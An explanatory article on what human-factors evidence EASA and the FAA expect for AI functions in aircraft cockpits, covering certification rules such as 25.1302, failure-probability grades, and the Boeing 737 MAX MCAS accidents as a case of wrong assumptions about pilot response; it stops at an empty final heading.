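# Human factors evidence for AI in safety-critical transport: what aviation regulators and certification bodies expect

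## What is human-factors evidence, and who asks for it in aviation?

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide, act and err when they work with equipment, and the use of that knowledge in design. Human-factors evidence is what a company gives a public authority to show that people can use its system safely. It includes task analyses, specialist evaluations, and tests with pilots or controllers in a simulator or in the air. It has to cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, for example whether a crew will notice that a system has failed and can then fly the aircraft without it.

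The two main authorities are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the European Union and some neighbouring countries, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does so for the United States. Each validates the other's approvals under a bilateral agreement, so a manufacturer with customers in both markets has to satisfy both. Both agencies are now fitting artificial intelligence into approval systems that predate it by decades.

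### How an aircraft or system gets approved

The company that asks for approval is called the applicant. For a new aircraft, it applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's finding that the design meets the safety requirements. A later change to the design, such as a new cockpit function, needs its own approval.

EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the agency's plain-language account of the process, describes four steps. First, the applicant presents the project and EASA establishes the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet, which are normally those in force on the date of application. The applicant then proposes a certification programme with a means of compliance for each requirement, which is the analysis, simulation, ground test or flight test it intends to use to show that the design complies. Showing compliance is the third and longest step, for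 which EASA allows five years for a large aircraft, with extensions. If the results satisfy EASA, it issues the certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, partly because the FAA also counts manufacturing approval, but the applicant and the regulator divide the work in much the same way.

The applicant produces the evidence, and the authority agrees the plan beforehand and judges the outcome, but does not check everything. Under Part 21, the EU's binding regulation on certification, EASA decides how deeply to look based on how likely it is that a breach of the requirements has gone unnoticed and how much harm the breach could do. The criteria in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* include the design's novelty and complexity, how critical it is to safety, and the applicant's past performance. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* requires the applicant to make the first proposal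 for how much EASA should verify. An AI function in a cockpit is novel almost by definition, so its maker should expect close attention.

### Which texts bind, and on whom

Much of what aviation authorities publish is not law. In Europe, the European Commission adopts the implementing rules as regulations, which bind everyone they apply to. Below them are certification specifications. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, these are non-binding technical standards that become binding on an applicant once they are part of its agreed certification basis. One of them, CS 25.1302, covers the equipment that flight crews use. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is a published way of meeting a rule. An applicant who follows it successfully is presumed to comply. Applicants may also propose another method, with evidence that it meets the intent of the rule. Guidance material only explains the requirements.

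In the US, unlike in Europe, the airworthiness standards for large aircraft are themselves regulations, set out in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's counterpart to the European AMC is the advisory circular. The FAA states in these circulars that they lack the force of law, and it may ask for more if it finds that following one would not produce compliance.

Both authorities use special conditions for inventions that their standards do not anticipate. EASA must prescribe them where a product has novel or unusual features that EASA's specifications do not adequately cover, and the conditions must establish an equivalent level of safety. Under *14 C.F.R. § 11.19*, a special condition is a regulation that applies to one particular aircraft design, so it is binding, but only for that design.

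Special conditions can make AI guidance binding before the general rules are finished. EASA has published exploratory, non-binding "concept papers" on machine learning since 2021. In the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency's director reported that EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions. The general European rules are still being developed. EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The FAA has worked with companies through issue papers tailored to each project.

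Two other kinds of body supply material but do not approve aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency established by a 1944 convention, helps governments agree on technical standards, which they then write into their own rules (ICAO, *Frequently Asked Questions*). A state may depart from an ICAO Standard, but Article 38 of the convention obliges it to notify ICAO of the difference. This obligation does not apply to ICAO's lower-ranking Procedures for Air Navigation Services. Albisinni (2022), a legal scholar, argues that ICAO's standards are highly effective for texts that are not formally binding. ICAO's work on AI is at an early stage. A working paper for its 2025 Assembly still asked it to survey current uses and begin work on foundational guidance.

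The standards committees consist largely of engineers from industry, along with people from the authorities and universities. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States run the main ones. Their documents matter when an authority recognises them as a valid way to comply with its rules, as the FAA has done with SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. A joint committee has worked on AI since 2019, and its main document, ED-324 (SAE's ARP6983), will cover developing and assuring machine-learning systems. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The date has since moved back to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft. A separate report on human-factors concerns, ER-43, is also a draft with the same target date.

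### One in a billion

Most aircraft equipment has to pass a test in which engineers list the ways each function could fail, grade each failure by the harm it would do, and show that more harmful failures are rarer. This test does not involve psychology. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses five grades, and the FAA has harmonised the terms with EASA's.

| Grade of failure | Effect on the flight crew | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
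|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on workload | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight increase in workload | 1 in 1,000 (for reference; no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant increase in workload, or physical discomfort | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Distress or workload so great that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

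The grades also cover damage to the aircraft and injury to passengers. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. US law requires such failures to be "extremely improbable" under section 25.1309, which the FAA last amended in its *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The one-in-a-billion figure is only a guideline in the circular.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is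 one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept this rough figure because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

Engineers reach such tiny probabilities by multiplying. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a backup device has already failed unnoticed, and the device it backs up fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, both devices will be out of action about once in a billion hours. The calculation is valid only if the parts fail at known rates and for unrelated reasons.

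The FAA regards quantitative assessments of crew error as not currently feasible, because a pilot's chance of a mistake depends on fatigue, training, the weather, what the display shows and what else is happening. Two pilots in one cockpit are also hardly independent, since the same display can mislead both. But many designs are safe only if the crew notices a failure and responds to it, so the FAA asks for a judgement instead. The applicant must verify that the system gives the indication the crew would need, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make that assessment, and in complex situations they confirm it with simulator or flight tests.

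If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may treat the crew's action as satisfactorily accomplished in the analysis. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system. This means the applicant has to classify a response that most crews would manage on most days as either good enough or not. A calculation to nine decimal places can therefore depend largely on a yes-or-no judgement about people, and the evidence for that judgement is human-factors evidence.

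### Four ways in which people and automation go wrong

Four concepts come up constantly in this work.

Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's time and attention. A late runway change raises it sharply, because the crew must reprogram the flight computer while descending, slowing down and answering the controller.

Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A crew focused on a faulty warning light may lose situation awareness and not notice that the aircraft has begun a slow descent.

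Over-reliance means accepting what a system does, or fails to do, without the checks its known limits call for. For example, a pilot over-relies on the autopilot by letting it follow a radio beam to the runway without comparing the altitude with the chart, even though the beam is known to be unreliable that day.

Mode confusion occurs when the automation is in one mode and the pilot believes it is in another. For example, a pilot who wants a descent angle of 3.3 degrees might dial in "33" while the autopilot is in vertical speed mode. The aircraft would then descend at 3,300 feet per minute, several times faster than intended.

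In the last case, nothing has broken, and the autopilot does what its designers intended. The problem is in how the person and the machine interact, so calculating the equipment's reliability will not reveal it.

### What changes when a function has learned its behaviour

Ordinary automation can be complicated and confusing, but people designed it. An autopilot holds an altitude because engineers wrote a requirement that it should, and other engineers can trace each part of the software back to a requirement. It has a finite number of modes, so a manual can list them and say when each one engages and disconnects, and a pilot can learn the list.

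In machine learning, by contrast, engineers choose a type of model and a body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the data well enough. For example, engineers don't write a description of a runway for a camera system that finds the runway and helps the crew line up for landing. The system learns what a runway looks like from many thousands of pictures, and the result is a large set of numerical weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes this as the unique characteristic of AI: the implementation is learned, rather than designed, and the links between the high-level requirements and the working algorithm are broken.

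One consequence for the pilot is that the AI component's limits are hard to state. The maker can declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is designed to work, such as daylight and a given visibility. But the actual limits depend on the images used to train it, whereas people set an autopilot's limits, which can also be intricate. Wet concrete at sunset with fresh tyre marks may fall within the declared conditions and still be unlike anything in the training data, and a pilot looking out of the window has no way of telling.

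A network's outputs are also hard to trace. When an autopilot behaves unexpectedly, a trained pilot can often work out which mode or sensor explains it. A network's answer comes from thousands of small multiplications, none of which means anything to a person. The maker is not much better placed, and the FAA accepts that abnormal behaviour of such a system may not be identifiable in advance. This affects the credit that safety analysis gives to crews. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway has not broken down, so a monitor that checks only for failed components will not raise an alert, and the crew may get no indication to recognise.

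Whether the system keeps learning in service also matters. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and it treats the second as a subject for research. Pilots can build up experience with a frozen system, but one that keeps changing could make their earlier training wrong.

The FAA and EASA do not fully agree on how much of this is new. The FAA would handle problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not. This approach has precedent, since pilots have always needed to understand the modes and malfunctions of their equipment. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, put more emphasis on how AI differs. It warned that operators may trust the outputs of learned systems too much or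 too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA sorts AI functions into levels by how much decision authority passes from the human to the system, and its proposed human-factors guidance builds on these levels. Both authorities still start from the existing rules, which a learned function in a cockpit has to meet first.

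## What do cockpit rules already demand of any automated system?

The main human-factors rule for large aircraft is numbered 25.1302 in both Europe and the United States. EASA added it to its certification specifications in 2007, and the FAA adopted its own version in 2013. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European rule and its guidance, AMC 25.1302. The American rule is in *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, on the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR). The American guidance is in the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). Applicants must comply with the rule in both jurisdictions, but the guidance is not binding.

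Both rules cover equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to operate the aircraft, whatever technology it contains. They therefore apply to a machine-learning function that shows pilots information or takes instructions from them, even though neither rule mentions AI.

Before 25.1302, applicants dealt with pilot error through scattered requirements, such as those on workload and the position of controls. Authorities sometimes approved designs that they knew contributed to mistakes, because they expected training or procedures to compensate. Both agencies now consider that approach often inappropriate. The applicant may still assume a qualified crew trained on the equipment, but must show that the design lets such a crew work safely in normal and abnormal conditions. The applicant must show this for each item on its own and in combination with the rest of the cockpit.

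### The four requirements

Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that pilots need for their tasks. EASA included this seemingly obvious requirement because it had reviewed its specifications and found no existing one. The applicant should list the tasks associated with each item of equipment and show that the crew can do them with the controls and displays provided. These include tasks in operating the equipment, such as typing in a flight plan, and flying tasks that the equipment supports, such as holding a speed using a marker on the speed scale.

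Paragraph (b) requires those controls and displays to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task, though too much precision can make a display hard to read. How accessible they must be depends on how urgent, frequent and long the task is, so an emergency control should take fewer steps than one for routine settings. Where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to see how their actions have affected the aircraft so that they can catch their own mistakes.

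Paragraph (c) requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour matters to the crew's tasks, and the crew must be able to intervene. The FAA explains that a qualified crew should be able to know what the system is doing and why. They need to know how to use it and where its limits are, but not its computer code. The agencies wrote this paragraph because automated systems had changed mode in ways crews did not understand or expect, and the resulting confusion had contributed to accidents. The crew must be able to do more than switch the system off. When a controller assigns a new altitude, for example, the pilots have to know which mode is active, what options they have for complying, how to select one, and how to check that the aircraft is responding.

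Paragraph (d) starts from the fact that good crews with good equipment still make errors. "To the extent practicable", the design must help them manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. These are errors that have already happened with similar equipment, or that general knowledge of human performance would predict. A designer can meet the requirement in one or more of four ways:

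- help the crew to detect the error or recover from it
- make its effects evident and ensure that the aircraft can still fly and land safely
- discourage the error, for instance with a guard over a switch or a request for confirmation
- build the system so that the error has no effect.

The word "practicable" refers to both cost and operation. A designer could put so many guards on an engine's shutdown controls that a pilot could not shut the engine down in time.

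### What the rule leaves out

Paragraph (d) does not apply to skill errors in manual flying, which other handling requirements cover. It also does not apply to sabotage, recklessness, or actions under threat of violence. The American text lists these cases separately, while the European text has the applicant assume that the crew is "acting in good faith", but the FAA intends the same effect.

A deliberate act can still be in good faith. The FAA gives the example of a crew that deliberately ignores a genuine alert because they take it for another nuisance alert. The applicant has to deal with this mistake because a design that produces frequent nuisance alerts helped to cause it. By contrast, EASA does not treat a pilot's misunderstanding of a controller's instruction as a reason to require a cockpit device to prevent it.

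Paragraph (c) also has an exception for what the guidance calls automatic systems, which need little or no interaction with the crew. Examples are yaw dampers, which stop the aircraft's nose from swinging from side to side, and the computers that control the engines. Pilots at most switch these systems on or off. Other parts of the specifications cover them.

### What designers should do

The two guidance documents share most of their wording and cover four main topics.

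Pilots should be able to tell controls apart by shape, position or label, and colour alone is usually not enough. If a designer replaces a text label with an icon, pilots should recognise the icon as quickly and reliably as the text, or the applicant should show that the difference is harmless. Controls needed to regain command of the aircraft should remain usable in dense smoke or in the severe vibration that follows the loss of an engine fan blade.

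The format of displayed information should suit the task. Digits are better when a pilot needs an exact value, and a dial or scale is better when the pilot has to watch for a value drifting out of range. Displays should avoid clutter, but automatic decluttering may hide something the crew needs. An applicant with a new way of managing displays cannot rely on analysis alone and should try it in realistic scenarios.

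EASA recommends few, clearly labelled modes and enough indication for pilots to notice when the system changes mode by itself. Displays should show pilots what the automation is doing, what its goal is and what it will do next. The system should alert pilots when the automation is near the limit of its authority or behaving abnormally. Pilots should be able to review a complex command before it takes effect.

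According to the guidance, a system often cannot distinguish a pilot's mistake from an intended action. A heading of 240 degrees is as valid as one of 210, so if a pilot selects the wrong one, the crew has to notice it on the display. If a pilot accidentally switches off a hydraulic pump, the resulting alert describes the state of the hydraulics, and the crew may wrongly conclude that the pump has failed. The guidance also warns against excessive protection from errors, because pilots may find ways around safeguards they consider a nuisance.

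Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a crew error, so neither agency sets a maximum error rate, and both tell applicants to keep this work separate from the failure calculations in the system safety assessment.

### How closely the authority looks

How much extra scrutiny a feature receives depends on its integration, complexity and novelty. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect how the crew operates the aircraft. Complexity is how complicated the system is for the crew, for example how many pieces of information they must use or whether one knob has several functions. Novelty covers new technology that works in new ways, new or unusual procedures, new ways of interacting with a system, and new uses of an old system that change the pilots' tasks.

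The applicant rates each feature on these properties and agrees with the authority which features need a closer look. It then draws up a matrix that pairs each feature with the applicable requirements and the means of showing compliance. The more integrated, complex and novel the feature is, the more rigorous those means should be. EASA does not expect simple items, or items similar to approved ones, to need more work than they did before the rule existed.

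The applicant also has to state what the feature is for in enough detail for the authority to judge it. A claim that a new display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, because a terrain map and an ordinary flight display both do that in different ways. The applicant should specify which assessments, decisions and actions it expects of the crew, and what other information it assumes they will use. Anyone proposing an AI assistant would benefit from being this specific.

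The complexity criterion suits AI less well. Suppose the runway-finding camera system marks the runway with a single symbol on a display. It would count as novel, since the FAA includes software among new technologies. But it would be simple from the crew's point of view, however many numerical weights the network contains. Under the guidance, a novel but simple feature should need less rigorous scrutiny than a novel and complex one. Judged only by what the pilots see, a learned function could therefore receive less human-factors attention than a conventional system with a complicated menu. An authority can correct for this, but it would have to consider more than how complex the system seems to the crew.

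The rule leaves much to judgement even for ordinary equipment. In 2018 a group of national certification authorities opened a work item, CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), because they were interpreting 25.1302 differently despite having harmonised the rule and the guidance. They have since closed the item.

### Alerts, autopilots and crew size

More specific rules add to 25.1302. One of these, 25.1322, sorts alerts by how urgently the crew must notice them and act. The categories below come from EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, which includes 25.1322 and its guidance.

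| Alert | When the crew must be aware | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Awareness needed, but not at once | Possibly afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The designer must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. These add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, and EASA warns that they may then ignore a real alert. For a learned hazard detector, this requirement can conflict with sensitivity, because a more sensitive detector usually produces more false alarms.

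Flight guidance systems have their own rule, 25.1329. These systems include the autopilot, the automatic thrust control, and the flight director, which displays cues for the pilot to follow. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) revised the American rule to address known vulnerabilities. FlightGlobal reported at the time that accidents and incidents involving large transport aircraft had prompted the change, which the FAA developed with EASA.

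The rule specifies how the crew must be able to intervene. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), each pilot must have a button on the control wheel that disconnects the autopilot quickly. In normal conditions, disconnecting it must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path and must trigger both a visual and an audible warning. The system must not create hazardous deviations even when it malfunctions, but this requirement assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. A similar assumption proved wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

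The circular also covers autopilots that hide a growing problem from the pilots. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot may hold the aircraft level by steering harder and harder to one side without the pilots noticing. When it reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft may suddenly roll. The FAA therefore recommends an alert well before that point, which it calls "bark before bite".

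Finally, 25.1523, *Minimum flight crew*, in the Code of Federal Regulations requires enough crew for safe operation, given each person's workload, how easily they can reach and operate the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft is approved for. *Appendix D to Part 25* lists six functions to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. A company that claims its AI will relieve pilots of navigation, for example, would also have to count the work of monitoring the AI. Extra workload does not rule a system out, since EASA may accept a display that takes up some of the pilots' time if the information is worth it.

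### The rules applied to one autopilot mode change

Suppose an aircraft is climbing to an altitude the pilot has selected. The autopilot's active mode holds a steady rate of climb. A second mode is armed, meaning it is ready to take over. As the aircraft approaches the selected altitude, the armed mode activates automatically and begins to level the aircraft off. This phase, called altitude capture, is brief.

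Under paragraph (a), the pilots need controls to select the altitude and the mode. They also need to know which mode is active, which is armed, and what the autopilot's target altitude is.

Paragraph (b) covers how pilots get this information. The FAA recommends showing it in their forward view, with active and armed modes in different places and colours. The position of the selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what the pilot selected rather than what the autopilot is doing. When an armed mode becomes active, its label should stand out for a short time, such as ten seconds. In the system described in Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, for example, armed modes appear in white and active ones in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse colours for ten seconds.

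Paragraph (c) is the reason for labelling such a brief phase. During altitude capture, a pilot's action may affect the aircraft differently than it would have a few seconds earlier, so pilots who do not know that capture has begun cannot predict what changing a setting will do. They also need to be able to exit capture, which they can do by pressing the disconnect button or selecting another mode.

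Paragraph (d) covers mistakes such as selecting the wrong altitude. Displaying the target altitude gives both pilots a chance to notice the mistake. If a pilot commands a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft, the two commands conflict. The FAA recommends that the system clearly indicate the conflict and make it apparent what it will do by default.

These measures may still not be enough, because experience in service has shown that pilots can miss mode labels, especially when busy. The FAA therefore tells applicants to consider what would happen if the crew did not notice a mode change, and to add an alert if necessary. This problem arises even with mode changes that engineers specified in full and pilots learned about in training.

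### What a learned function strains first

In the second issue of its non-binding concept paper on machine learning, EASA considers 25.1302 and its guidance a "valid initial framework" for Level 1 AI, which supports the pilot's work. EASA considers the existing guidance sufficient for Level 1A systems, such as one that helps pilots see other aircraft, because it does not expect them to change how pilots work. For Level 1B, which includes an assistant that proposes the best diversion, it sees a need for new guidance on explaining the system's output to the pilot. From Level 2A upwards, where the AI carries out predefined tasks to help the pilot, EASA would also adapt the existing human-factors requirements.

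EASA's traffic detector is a good test case because it belongs to the least demanding level. Suppose it draws a box on a display around each aircraft its camera finds. Machine learning doesn't make the requirements for suitable controls and clear information any harder to meet. The box has to be legible, distinct from other symbols and visible in sunlight.

The requirement in paragraph (c) that behaviour be predictable is the first that becomes hard to meet. Pilots need to know what a system will do in foreseeable circumstances, but not its inner logic, so the fact that nobody can interpret the network's weights is not in itself a breach. For the detector, pilots need to know when it is likely to miss an aircraft, perhaps a white glider in front of a bright cloud. Its maker cannot list every such case, whereas it could list all of an autopilot's modes.

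The usual remedies do not help much. Simple modes and clear labels make mode changes easier to follow, but the detector may be in the same mode when it finds an aircraft and when it misses one. It could warn the crew that it is near its limits, but only if it can detect this. The crew is also less able to intervene, since a pilot who sees an empty display has no reason to act.

Paragraph (d) is also harder to apply to learned functions, because it relies partly on experience with similar equipment to identify likely errors, and learned functions have little service history in cockpits. General knowledge of human performance fills some of the gap. Pilots who have used a good detector for months may look out of the window less. This over-reliance falls within the rule because it is a good-faith error that the design helps to cause, although the FAA's example of such an error involves pilots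 who trust a system too little, not too much. EASA's conclusion that Level 1A needs no new guidance depends on pilots continuing to look outside as they did before, which an applicant can test.

The exception for automatic systems raises a different problem. Suppose a learned function adjusted the flight controls to smooth out turbulence and needed no input from the crew. The guidance would appear to exempt it from paragraph (c), as it does yaw dampers. This makes sense for a conventional yaw damper, because engineers have specified its behaviour and pilots rarely need to think about it. But a learned function might behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and the pilots would then have to work out what was happening and stop it. With the exemption, its maker would not have had to show under paragraph (c) that pilots could predict its behaviour or intervene.

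## What did the Boeing 737 MAX accidents show about assumed pilot behaviour?

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a false sensor reading triggered an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to counter such a fault promptly, but the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

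Three official documents examine that assumption. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), covers the first crash. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) contains recommendations from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that reviewed the certification at the FAA's request. The panel's recommendations came from individual members and did not need a consensus.

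### How MCAS worked

The stabiliser is the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser's angle with switches on the control wheel, so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, the elevator cannot compensate.

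The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to KNKT, MCAS also kept the handling similar enough to the older model's that pilots could switch without simulator training.

The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold.
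2. It moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

This cycle kept repeating while the sensor was stuck on a high reading. Whenever the pilots trimmed back less than MCAS had trimmed forward, the difference carried over to the next cycle. Two full cycles without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the system so that this did not work while MCAS was operating.

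Pilots could keep control by trimming all the way back each time. They could also disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had to judge how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it should not. The NTSB lists four assumptions behind its answer:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
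- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls.
- Pilots follow the memorised procedures they have trained for.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

KNKT reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance, which assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds. The JATR gives a total of four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by a little over one degree, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome that easily.

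The JATR traced these figures to FAA instructions for flight tests. After recognising a malfunction, a test pilot must wait at least three seconds before correcting it, to allow for the reaction time of a pilot in service. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this minimum delay into an assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

The panel found no studies supporting the figures. The three-second assumption dates from decades ago, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. FAA studies found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes.

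Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly to unintended MCAS activation in normal flight, so it graded the failure as "major", which allows at most about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, rather than "hazardous", which allows one in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated from the MAX fleet's short service history that angle-of-attack sensors failed about once in a million hours. At that rate, a single sensor was reliable enough for a major failure but failed about ten times too often for a hazardous one. KNKT concluded that a more severe grade should have led Boeing to avoid relying on one sensor.

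Boeing graded the failure as hazardous for a wider range of flight conditions that aircraft rarely enter. According to the JATR, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in those conditions, so the system could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the one-in-10-million limit. The panel said this calculation was not standard industry practice, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

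### What the crews faced

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A newly fitted sensor on the left side read about 20 degrees too high. This set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and it kept shaking for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong, and alerts showed that they disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS began activating after the crew retracted the flaps. KNKT found that it activated 12 times over about 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

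The next crew faced the same combination of alerts. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The second time, the captain began trimming after eight seconds. MCAS went on to activate more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim back enough. The force needed on the column eventually exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The crew never carried out the cutout procedure.

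These pilots pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, as quickly as Boeing had assumed they would react, but KNKT points out that they were responding to the force on the column, not to MCAS. Pulling back held the nose up temporarily but did not move the stabiliser. One crew took minutes to work out what was happening, and the other crew never did.

The fault did not resemble the runaway stabiliser the crews had trained for. A runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped, could be overridden with the trim switches, and started again five seconds later. The noise of the stick shaker may have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning, one of the cues Boeing relied on pilots to notice. The crews also did not know about MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the operating manual and the FAA had agreed.

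The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and included an instruction to use the cutout switches. According to the NTSB, this crew also had the stick shaker, conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and a general caution alert. They used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down at that point. They could then move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel, which the JATR notes becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft began its final dive.

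### A simulator test without the alerts

Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the force on the column and see the nose drop. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause this movement, so the test included no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts.

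Boeing explained that it was studying the response to unintended MCAS activation regardless of the cause. The stabiliser moves the same way whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the pilots, because in a real failure they would have to decide which of several alerts to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response.

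The JATR also contrasts a test pilot who knows which malfunction is coming, and what to do about it, with an airline pilot on a routine flight who expects none.

Accounts differ on how much stabiliser movement the pilots experienced in the simulator. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees, for use at high speed, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for low speed. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and that the grade stayed the same. KNKT says that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees. The JATR found that Boeing did not update its system safety assessment when it added the low-speed values.

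Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilots would trim the aircraft back fully each time. Boeing therefore did not test the scenario that later occurred in both accidents.

The "major" grade, which rested on an untested assumption about pilots, also meant that Boeing did not have to study in detail how individual faults spread through a system. These studies were required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. KNKT believes that such a study could have identified the dependence on one sensor.

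The JATR also found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to 25.1302, the human-factors rule for cockpit equipment, and that nobody had designed human-factors tests for the system. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

### How Boeing and the investigators explain the accidents

Boeing's main defence is that it followed the accepted method, and the investigators agree that its assumptions matched FAA guidance. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual because the system worked automatically, Boeing did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation, and it believed that existing procedures covered a failure.

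The JATR found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to separate groups. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people and had an office of 45 to oversee it. The panel did not object to delegation itself, but believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Investigators disagree about the pilots' part in the second accident. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause. The NTSB objected that the report's finding on missing MCAS documentation was misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people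 involved in the investigation believed that pilot performance played an even greater role than the design and certification mistakes. Even if they are right, Boeing's assessment depended on a prediction of crew performance that was wrong on all three flights.

### What has changed

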